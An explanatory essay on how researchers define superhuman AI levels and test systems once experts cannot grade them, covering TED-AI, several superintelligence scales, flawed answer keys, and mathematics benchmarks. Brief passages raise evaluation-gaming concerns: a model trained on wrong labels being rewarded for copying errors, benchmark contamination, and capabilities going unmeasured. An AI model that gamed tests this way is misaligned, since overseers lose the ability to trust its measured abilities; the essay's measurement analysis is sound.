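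Greenblatt chose to compare AI with human experts as of January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. He did this partly so that an AI would not be compared with people using that same AI. He also wanted to avoid comparisons with future people whose abilities AI had greatly increased, because he thought these could mislead and would be harder to reason about. We know roughly what experts could do in 2023, but can only guess what they will be able to do with the AI of 2030.

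Using a fixed date makes the comparison less relevant to real decisions. By the time TED-AI exists, no employer will be choosing between it and an expert with the tools of 2023. Employers will want to know whether an expert working with the AI does better than the AI alone. An AI could beat every unaided expert and still do better with an expert's help, for instance if the expert caught a few of its mistakes.

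Genewein and colleagues consider defining a system as superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence" and decide against it, partly because it might be a much harder standard to meet. They also worry that readers would conclude that people were no longer needed at all, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they found worthwhile.

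An AI could meet Greenblatt's definition of TED-AI without making human work obsolete. The definition allows for experts who still add something to the AI's work, and as one reader noted, employers would presumably still hire people for tasks where people were five times cheaper than the AI.

### Can a team beat an AI that beats each of its members?

People with different strengths can form a team that is better than any of them alone. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models this with an imaginary economy of coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A third group, the coordinators, scores 1 at both but is good at helping others work together.

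To find how productive a team is at a given size, the model averages its members' scores for each skill and then combines the two averages, *a* and *b*, into a single number that they call competence:

*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either skill is low. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. Three hypothetical AI systems can be added for comparison:

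| Worker or team | Coding | Writing | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Writer alone | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Equal mix of coders and writers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second AI | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Third AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first AI is more than twice as competent as any one person, but loses to the mixed team. Making copies of it doesn't help, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so their average is still 4 and 4.

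Imas and colleagues define their levels of AI using a convex hull, the set of all average scores that some mix of people could produce. On a plot of coding against writing, the hull is the triangle with the coder, the writer and the coordinator at its corners. The first AI lies inside the triangle, so they call it "minimal AGI". Only the third AI is "supercompetent", meaning that it beats every human at every productive skill. A superintelligent AI must dominate the whole hull, with coordination counted as another ability.

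If we consider only coding and writing, an AI dominates the hull exactly when it is supercompetent. A team's average score at a skill can't exceed its best member's score, so an AI that beats the best coder and the best writer also beats every team's average at both. The stricter definition therefore differs only because it also includes coordination.

The second AI lies outside the triangle and is more competent than any human team, even though a coder is much better than it at coding. This result depends on averaging the team members' skills. If a team could give all the coding to coders and all the writing to writers, it would score 9 at both and outperform the second AI. For work such as finding a proof, where one excellent attempt is worth more than many mediocre ones, the best member probably matters more than the average, so Greenblatt's comparison with the best expert at each task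 is safer.

Coordination matters a lot in the model because it determines how well a firm works as it grows. The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their most productive firm has six people. Above a score of 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes. A supercompetent AI with ordinary human coordination works best in groups of about seven copies. In the paper's example, the human coordinators still find work alongside it, even though they would come last in any test of people working alone.

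Managing colleagues remotely is a cognitive task, so Greenblatt's definition covers coordination. But coordination makes up only a few of the thousands of tasks, so an AI that was poor at it might still lead on 99% of them. Thousands of copies of that AI could achieve much less together than you would expect from its score. This weakness is plausible. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They stress that the model's outcomes follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts.

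### Is generality the wrong target?

Some researchers think the idea of a generally capable AI is a mistake. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we fail to notice how many others we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player only by human standards. Yann LeCun, a co-author and pioneer of modern AI, has argued about this publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

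Hassabis replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it matters little for TED-AI, whose definition requires only a list of things people can do and an AI that does them better, whether or not human intelligence is general.

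The paper holds that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. The feasibility objection to definitions that cover every computable task relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. An AI with finite resources would also have almost nothing to devote to each of infinitely many tasks. But the theorem concerns averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The tasks people do are a small set with a great deal in common, and a skill such as reading is useful in almost any job.

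Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialised AI will beat a general one built with the same resources. They may be right, but TED-AI only has to beat human experts, and it could do that even if a specialised AI beat it in every field. It could also use specialised programs when it needed them. They also note that some current models send each question to a specialised part of the network.

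They argue that it is inconsistent to use the word "general" in a definition limited to human tasks, which is one of their reasons for rejecting the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. This objection is about the name, since the ten abilities in that definition would be just as testable under another one.

The objection about assessment is harder to answer. Goldfeder and colleagues say that testing what an AI can do means testing it on an ever-growing and poorly defined set of tasks. Testers could use a random sample instead of trying every task. An AI that beats top experts on less than 99% of tasks would have under a 5% chance of beating them on all 299 tasks in a random sample. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would require 2,995 tasks, each with a top expert to compete against. That would be expensive but possible if people agreed on a list of tasks to sample from. *Definitional alignment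 before capability alignment* (2026) observes that, at present, the party claiming that its AI is general also chooses the tasks and can widen or narrow the set afterwards.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace generality with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task that people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure how quickly the AI learns. But testers would still have to choose which tasks it should learn, and the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful. The proposal is also close to TED-AI. Greenblatt's amended definition already allows an AI to lack knowledge that it could pick up on the job, and an AI that could quickly learn to beat people at anything would soon meet the rest of the definition.

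Their case for specialisation is more persuasive as a prediction about what companies will build. Developers have good reason to improve AI at valuable work and little reason to fix weaknesses that cost nobody much money. AI could then surpass experts at research, programming and persuasion years before it qualified as TED-AI, and many of the effects people expect from TED-AI could arrive before it does.

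## How have researchers tried to define levels above the best humans?

Greenblatt's definition of very generally superhuman AI requires it to "greatly dominate" people but leaves open by how much. Researchers have tried to define superhuman levels more exactly in at least six ways. Bostrom divided superhuman minds into kinds. Other definitions require an AI to outperform every person, to beat an entire research field, to exceed the best person by a multiple of the range of human ability, or to beat groups of experts by a statistically significant margin. The most abstract approach averages an AI's performance over every task that a computer could generate, without comparing it to people.

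These definitions give different results even for a simple case. An AI slightly better than the best human expert at every cognitive task would reach the top level of one scale but fall well short on another. On a third, its level would depend on how many copies its owner could afford to run.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in where their advantage comes from. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence, which might cope partly by being very small or existing in a virtual world. A collective superintelligence is best at work that can be divided into parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it.

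*Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Greenblatt emphasises this kind of superintelligence in his top rung, and it is the hardest to separate from the other kinds. A person with enough paper and time could work through any computer program by hand, one step at a time. In principle, then, people can already do anything a superintelligent program could do, only more slowly.

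Bostrom's definition avoids this by referring to tasks that people can't do in practice. Suppose a chess program examines a hundred million positions a second and a person takes a minute over each. The person would need about 190 years to do one second of the program's work, and could finish it without understanding why the chosen move was good. They would also need someone to have written the program they were following. So the difference in quality is real in practice, but where it begins depends on how much time and help we allow the person.

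A machine's speed and the number of copies are easy to measure, but there is no unit for the quality of its thinking. If a machine did something no person could do in practice, that would show its thinking was better than ours, but a list of such feats wouldn't tell us whether one machine's thinking was twice as good as another's.

### Outranking every person

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated AI by rank. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, has separate columns for narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly defined set, and general ones, which do a wide range of mental work including learning new skills. Both use the same five levels of performance:

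| Level | Minimum performance | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
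| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

A general system has to reach the stated performance on most cognitive tasks, and at level 5 it counts as artificial superintelligence. Both the imaginary AI that slightly beats every expert and one that is enormously more capable would qualify, so the framework in effect merges Greenblatt's top two rungs.

Morris and colleagues expect level 5 systems to do things people can't, as well as do better at the things people can. Such a system might decode thoughts from brain signals, make very accurate predictions from huge amounts of data, or communicate with animals. Any AI that can do a task no human can do automatically outperforms every human at it. Testers might try to distinguish superhuman levels by counting such abilities, but they would need a list of tasks that people can't do, and most entries would be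 guesses.

Researchers also haven't settled how broad a system's abilities must be for it to count as general. Morris and colleagues think the required share of tasks will be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also perform unevenly. They don't propose a benchmark, but they say it should be a "living" one to which testers can keep adding tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework classifies systems only as narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality instead. Those levels would help describe systems that are superhuman at, say, a third of all cognitive tasks, but they wouldn't extend the performance scale any higher.

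*The Relativity of AGI* objects that "human" is a poorly defined standard, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. This is a serious problem for the 50th or 90th percentile, which changes with the group being measured. It matters less for level 5, since the best person in the world is also the best in any smaller group they belong to. Morris and colleagues leave open which tools the person should have. They give the example of a self-driving car, where the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace.

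"Better than 100% of people" is a hard standard to check. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The tests would cover ten faculties, including reasoning, memory, attention and social cognition, and each system would get a percentile for each faculty. They considered requiring an AI to match the best person in the sample, but noted that it is hard to estimate the uncertainty in a maximum.

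Testers can learn little about the very best people from a random sample. If an AI outscores all 1,000 people in one, testers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the population would beat it. Among five billion adults, that is up to 15 million people. To rule out all but a handful, testers would have to examine nearly everyone. They could instead test the best people directly, which works in chess because players compete and keep records, but not in contract negotiation, where nobody knows who the world's best is.

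Burnell and colleagues also use a much less demanding reference group, adults who finished school. Most of these adults are not experts in any given field, whereas Morris and colleagues compare an AI only with people who have the relevant skill. An AI at the 99th percentile of Burnell and colleagues' sample might therefore be well below level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a related criticism, that the framework does not fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels. It also notes that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising the levels, so an AI company that wrote the scale can later change it at its own discretion.

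### Beating an entire research field

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, and the AI must outperform them in perhaps a tenth of that time. It has to beat the best result they could achieve under any arrangement, including one where a brilliant member works alone.

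The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't build a superintelligence themselves, and ten years seems too short for that. Real AI researchers started with the same technology in 2010 and had built nothing close by 2020, even though their technology kept improving.

For example, 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 years of work in ten years, and the AI would have about one year to do better. If an AI only matched a good expert but ran ten times as fast, 30,000 copies could do the same amount of work in that year. Genewein and colleagues allow for this, since their superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. In Bostrom's terms, speed and numbers could therefore be almost enough, if the copies coordinated as well as the experts. Whether the AI that slightly beats every expert qualifies might then depend on how many chips its owner has.

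Some problems can't be solved ten times faster at any level of intelligence. If the best evidence about a drug comes from following patients for ten years, a more intelligent system could design a better study, but the study would still take ten years. Genewein and colleagues count such delays among the basic limits on a superintelligence, and this limit applies to any experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough. The definition requires superiority at "virtually all" tasks, so it allows for a few of these problems, but perhaps not for the large part of science that depends on slow experiments.

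Nobody can run this contest, because tens of thousands of experts would have to agree to work for ten years without any tool invented since 2010. Genewein and colleagues use it to convey how far superintelligence is above what they call AGI, an AI at roughly the level of the median person, and don't intend it as a test. An AI that matched experts at everything would fall somewhere between the two, and they see no need to name that level because they regard intelligence as a continuum.

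Genewein and colleagues rejected "human obsolescence", the point at which adding people no longer improves an AI's results, partly because it might set the bar much higher. If researchers could use each new AI to become more capable, an AI might outperform all of present-day science and still fail the test, because those researchers would keep finding ways to improve its results.

The rejected definition has the practical advantage of not needing imaginary experts from 2010. Testers could apply it today by comparing an AI working alone with the same AI working with a team of people. They could try larger teams and different tasks, and track whether the benefit of adding people shrank with each new system. They would learn when people had stopped contributing, but not how much more capable the AI had become after that.

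### Twice the human range

AI Futures Project uses the range of human ability as its unit. In its forecasting model, an artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional has ability *m* and the best human has ability *b*, the AI needs at least

*b* + 2(*b* − *m*)

This puts a number on Greenblatt's "greatly". It also separates superintelligence from TED-AI, an earlier milestone in the model. A similar milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", applies only to AI research. It requires an AI to be twice as far above the best researcher at an AI company as that person is above the median one.

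Chess is a good place to try the formula because players already have ratings. The best human is at 2837 and the best programs are near 3700. The remaining number is the rating of the median professional:

| Rating of the median professional | Best human's lead | Rating the AI needs | Program rated 3700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1337 | 5511 | Fails |
| 2406 | 431 | 3699 | Just passes |
| 2500 | 337 | 3511 | Passes |

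A player rated 1500 is an ordinary club player, and a grandmaster is rated about 2500. The definition specifies a professional, which favours the higher figure, since few people can earn a living playing at club level. But the result changes at a rating of about 2406, close to the usual standard for an international master, the title below grandmaster. Whether the best program is superintelligent at chess therefore depends on the strength of human professionals, specifically whether the median one is an international master or a grandmaster.

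The highest requirement, a chess rating of 5511, may be impossible to meet. Today's best program would score about one point in 34,000 games against a player with that rating. But chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and strong programs are hard to beat. If today's best program drew even one game in a hundred against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player's rating would be only about 4620. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible one, called headroom, might then be too small for any machine to qualify.

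The choice of unit can matter even more than the choice of professional. If we apply the formula to playing strength, which grows tenfold with every 400 Elo points, the best human is about 7 times as strong as a grandmaster. The AI has to be about 19 times as strong as the grandmaster, which corresponds to a rating of 3010. If we start from the club player instead, the required rating rises only to 3028. On this scale, the AI never needs more than three times the best human's strength. The best program is already about 144 times as strong as the best human, so it passes easily whoever the median professional is.

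Work without ratings has the same problem. Suppose the median programmer finishes a job in ten hours and the best one in five, and we want an AI whose lead over the best programmer is twice the best programmer's lead over the median. The same two times give different answers depending on how we measure the lead. If we measure it in hours, the best programmer leads by five, so the AI would have to finish in minus five hours. If we measure it in jobs per hour, the AI has to finish in two and a half hours. If we measure it in doublings of speed, the best programmer is one doubling ahead of the median, so the AI must be two doublings ahead of the best and finish in an hour and a quarter.

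The definition is exact only once someone chooses a unit, and for most cognitive tasks no unit is obviously right. AI Futures Project acknowledges a related weakness, calling its model's translation of AI research ability into general ability very rough. Still, anyone who accepts a unit can define any number of higher levels by replacing twice the gap with four or eight times the gap.

### A statistically significant lead

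Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, wanted levels that an auditor could check. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use.) The scale runs from AAI-0, which is fixed office automation, through AAI-4, which is full AGI, to AAI-5, superintelligence. At the top level, testers sort tasks into families and compare the AI with groups of experts working under the same limits on cost and equipment. The AI's margin on a family *F* is

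*m*(*F*) = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub>) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>H</sub> are the average quality of the AI's work and the experts' work, each scored from 0 to 1. The number of tasks in the family is *n*, and *s* is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference in quality between the AI's work and the experts' work. To pass, the AI has to reach a threshold for *m* on every family, which the testers announce beforehand. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2, which is roughly the usual 95% standard for statistical significance.

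The formula measures how sure testers can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI averages 0.71 and the experts 0.70, and *s* is 0.1. With 25 tasks the margin is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks the margin is 2 and the AI passes, and with 10,000 it is 10, even though the AI is no better. Testers could measure the size of the lead by leaving out √*n*, which would give 0.1 every time, but they would still need to decide how large a lead counts as superintelligence.

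An AI that slightly beats groups of experts could therefore pass this part of the definition if the test were long enough. But AAI-5 has five more conditions, which cover the AI's coordination and understanding of the world, its cost, how often it successfully adds new tools or revises itself, whether its self-improvement is slowing down, and its progress on an overall index.

The condition on self-improvement requires that an AI's gains from each further unit of spending not shrink on at least 80% of families, and shrink at most slightly on the rest. This excludes an AI that far surpasses every expert but has stopped improving. Containing such an AI would probably be about as hard as if it were still improving, so the condition fits a definition of rapid progress better than one of a capability level.

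The overall index looks more promising for separating superhuman levels. It combines ten scores, including planning, memory and economic output, into a number from 0 to 1. To reach AAI-5, a system has to close most of the gap between its AAI-4 index and a perfect score. Under one version of the rule, testers choose a factor and the gap has to shrink by that factor twice. With a factor of 3, an index of 0.91 would have to rise to 0.99. Further levels could each require the gap to shrink again.

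However, each of the ten scores reaches its maximum at a chosen reference point, and Chojecki suggests the performance of a team of experts as one such point. A system slightly better than the team and a system vastly better would then both get full marks. Testers could choose harder reference points, but they would have to know what performance far above an expert team looks like. Chojecki also lets testers compare AI with the best existing automated systems instead of people. That test could keep getting harder as the systems improved, but passing it would only show that an AI was better than earlier systems.

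The paper contains a proof that a "baby AGI" at AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 after a finite amount of spending. The proof assumes that every score, as well as the AI's margin over the experts, keeps rising by some minimum amount per unit of spending until it reaches its threshold. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so anyone who doubts it will doubt that progress continues at a minimum rate.

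### Averaging over every computable task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that makes no reference to people. It treats a task as an environment, a program that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. An agent is anything that chooses actions, so it could be a person or a machine. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

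The symbols have the following meanings:

- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could run, with rewards scaled so that the total in any environment is at most 1.
- *μ* is one of those environments, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
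- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that collects half of the available reward in the simpler environment adds 1/16 to its score, far more than a perfect result in the other could add. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

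Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones a higher probability, using the same weights as the score. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of environments that predicted the observation badly. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the environments that remain possible. It explores as long as the information is likely to be useful later.

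No agent achieves a higher weighted average reward across environments than AIXI, so it marks the upper end of the scale. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, and that a specialised program can beat it on a particular benchmark. They use AIXI to argue that human ability is only one point on a continuum that extends well beyond it.

Nobody can compute the score, because finding *K*(*μ*) requires showing that no shorter program produces the environment, which means knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. AIXI needs the same information, so nobody can build it either. Programmers can build approximations that improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts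 of it for steady gains.

The score also depends on which computer runs the programs, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose one agent gets full reward in environment X and none in Y, and a second agent does the reverse. If the program for X is 2 bits long on one reference machine and the program for Y is 5, the first agent scores 1/4 and the second 1/32. On a different machine, those lengths could be reversed, and so would the ranking. Any machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, which is why mathematicians often disregard the choice of machine, but a 100-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

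Even if researchers agreed on a machine, the score would be a poor measure of ability at work that people care about. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text. If the shortest program for a task is that long, the task's weight is about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>, and a realistic simulation of an office or a laboratory would need far more than 125 characters. An AI could go from useless to superhuman at such a task, and the task's own contribution to its score would hardly change. Genewein and colleagues don't apply the score literally and suggest it could be restricted to tasks of present and future human interest. But under a strict limit, many of the guarantees about AIXI would no longer hold, and somebody would again have to choose the tasks.

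### Which definition works best?

The six definitions make different compromises between what testers can measure and how far the scale extends:

| Definition | Compared with | Measurable now? | Separates superhuman levels? | An AI slightly better than every expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's three kinds | A typical human mind, or existing groups | Speed and numbers only | By speed and numbers only | Unclear |
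| Morris and colleagues | Every person | Only where someone can identify the best people | No | Superintelligent |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | No | No | Depends on its speed and number of copies |
| AI Futures Project | The best human and the median professional | Only where ability has an agreed unit | Yes, given the unit | Not superintelligent |
| Chojecki | Groups of experts | Largely | Not once scores reach their maximum | Could pass the test of margin but fail others |
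| Legg-Hutter score | Nobody | No, even in principle | Yes, given a reference machine | Has no threshold |

Legg co-authored three of these, the two from Google DeepMind and the score that bears his name. The score is useful for showing that ability can in theory keep rising far beyond the best humans, the five levels for describing existing systems, and the contest with a research field for conveying how large a gap "superintelligence" might imply.

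The AI Futures Project's definition comes closest to Greenblatt's top level, because it requires a large lead over the best people and specifies the size of that lead. It works well in a forecasting model, where the modeller has to choose a unit of measurement anyway. It would work badly in an agreement between AI companies, because a company could probably find a unit by which its system fell just short.

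The comparison with groups could be the easiest to turn into a longer scale. Testers can already compare an AI with teams of five or fifty people on the same project. Extending the scale to a thousand experts and then a hundred thousand would take it further past the best individual, in a unit familiar to anyone who has worked in a team. But beyond a few hundred people, testers would have to estimate what the group could do, and extra people would help less and less. In the imaginary economy of coders and writers described earlier, the most productive firm had only six members. On a problem where the hundredth expert adds nothing, an AI that beats a hundred experts also beats a hundred thousand, so larger groups can't extend the scale.

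## How can a system be tested when experts can no longer grade its work?

Most of these definitions require somebody to judge whether an AI's work is better than the best human work. That judgment requires ground truth, a correct answer or outcome that people can establish without relying on the system they are testing. Experts usually supply it by writing the questions and answers or by marking the results. Once a system knows more than the experts, its score depends on their mistakes as well as its own.

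### Where ground truth comes from

Besides expert judgement, ground truth can come from a mechanical check, a contest or an outcome in the world. Tests of these other kinds can keep working past the best humans, but they differ in cost and delay:

| Source | Example | Cost and delay | Past the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | A computer checks every step of a proof, or runs a program | Cheap and quick once someone has stated the task exactly | Works |
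| Contest | Two programs play chess | Cheap, given a suitable opponent | Works, but only ranks the players |
| Outcome in the world | Testers count a self-driving car's accidents | Often slow and expensive | Works if somebody records the outcome |
| Expert judgement | Doctors label a set of scans | Takes up experts' time | Fails |

Mechanical checks work because an answer can be far easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm that a program sorted a million names correctly by checking that the output is in order and contains the same names, without understanding how the program works. It is harder to specify the task fully. A program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a case nobody thought to include, and nobody can state exactly what makes a program pleasant to use.

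Systems can be tested against each other without expert graders, because a contest only needs rules for deciding who won. For example, one system could attack a computer network while another defends it, much as chess programs compete. Like Elo ratings, this method can't measure work that has no opponent.

Measuring outcomes takes more testing as a system improves, because its failures become rarer. If a self-driving car has no accidents in *n* miles, testers can be 95% confident that it has fewer than about 3/*n* accidents per mile. To show that it has fewer than one accident per million miles, they need about three million miles without an accident, and to show that it is ten times safer than that, they need about thirty million.

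Test conditions can also hide how good a system is. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, considers self-driving cars already safer than human drivers, but notes that they must obey the speed limit. At legal speeds, a car that would still be safer than people at twice the speed might look only slightly better than one that wouldn't.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans as showing cancer or not, and 100 of their labels are wrong. An AI is right about 950 of the scans, and its mistakes are independent of the doctors' mistakes. It will agree with the labels on 855 scans where both are right and on 5 where both are wrong, so it scores 86%. A doctor who makes the same mistakes as the labels scores 100%, despite being right about only 90% of the scans.

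More generally, if the AI is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on a share *e*, then

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With a key that is wrong on 10% of questions, this gives:

| Who takes the test | Truly right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| AI with unrelated mistakes | 95% | 86% |
| AI with unrelated mistakes | 99% | 89.2% |
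| Perfect AI | 100% | 90% |
| Doctor who shares the key's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

Suppose an AI is graded against doctors' labels, 10% of which are wrong. Raising its true accuracy from 95% to 99% would cut its mistakes by four-fifths but raise its score by only about three points. It can score above 90% only by repeating some of the doctors' errors, so beyond that point a higher score is a bad sign. Training the AI on these labels would reward it for copying those errors.

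Testers could ask several doctors to label each scan and drop the scans they disagree about. This would remove careless mistakes but keep those that all the doctors make. It would also remove many of the hardest scans, where a superhuman system would have the best chance to outperform the doctors.

Manheim's example starts with a chess tester in 1970 who asks grandmasters to grade a program's moves. This would have worked for decades, because programs that played more like grandmasters also won more games. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Testers could still have chess programs play each other, but they can't test a system that reads medical scans this way. If the system spots a cancer that no doctor can see, the doctors' answer key counts it as a false alarm. The patient may be diagnosed a year later, but that would show the system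 was right only if someone went back to check.

Treatment recommendations are even harder to test. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors consider harmful, they will refuse to give it, and nobody will learn whether the patient would have recovered. A trial could settle the question, but doctors would have to give patients a treatment they believed was worse. Manheim concludes that AI could become superhuman in many fields without our knowing, which worries him because some of those abilities may be dangerous.

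He may be too pessimistic about how soon expert judgement fails. People can often recognise a good answer they would never have found, especially if someone explains it. A mathematician may need only a week to check a proof that nobody had found in fifty years. Expert grading probably remains useful for a while after AI passes the experts, then gets worse as explanations become harder to follow.

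### Can mathematicians still set the test?

Mathematics lets us compare these kinds of testing because experts or a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians traditionally write proofs in ordinary language for other mathematicians to read, but they can also write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems that required full written arguments. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

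Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 avoids most of this work by using very difficult problems with known solutions. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a run in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives a score of 98% for the model and calls the tier saturated. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 so it could check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on the problems the company had seen.

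The problems already had human solutions, so the test could show that Astra had caught up with the people who wrote it, but not how far Astra had surpassed them.

Unsolved problems don't have this limit. In 2026 Epoch made a set of 68 unsolved questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's questions, chose them from 652 that were still open, based on their mathematical interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

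Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. The model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and can't use the internet. Another program then checks that the model has proved the exact statement Epoch supplied, without adding assumptions. In the first results, Astra solved two of the conjectures, and four other leading models solved none.

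Astra's success on those two problems was repeatable. Epoch ran further attempts with larger budgets, and across all its runs Astra solved one of the problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more problems at least once each. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Most of that money went on failed attempts, while the successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each.

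The lowest of these scores are hard to interpret. Four models with scores of zero could differ a lot in ability. A model might also solve a problem but run out of money before it could write the proof in Lean. After an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page paper, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove an earlier result that the paper could cite.

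An open problem also may not be difficult for people. Some Erdős problems have had little attention, and others have already been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions. Bloom chose Epoch's set with more care, but solving one of those problems still only shows that a model has done something people had not yet done.

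The set is also quickly losing its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Future models may learn those solutions during training, so Epoch can compare models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI solved many of those 17 problems as part of a larger experiment. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* traces them to an evaluation that OpenAI expanded after the model did too well on its existing mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing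 as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of everything it had asked the model. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed in general that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

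For the rest, readers depended on OpenAI or on their own checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. It also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts needed correction or withdrawal almost at once, and others probably contain errors too.

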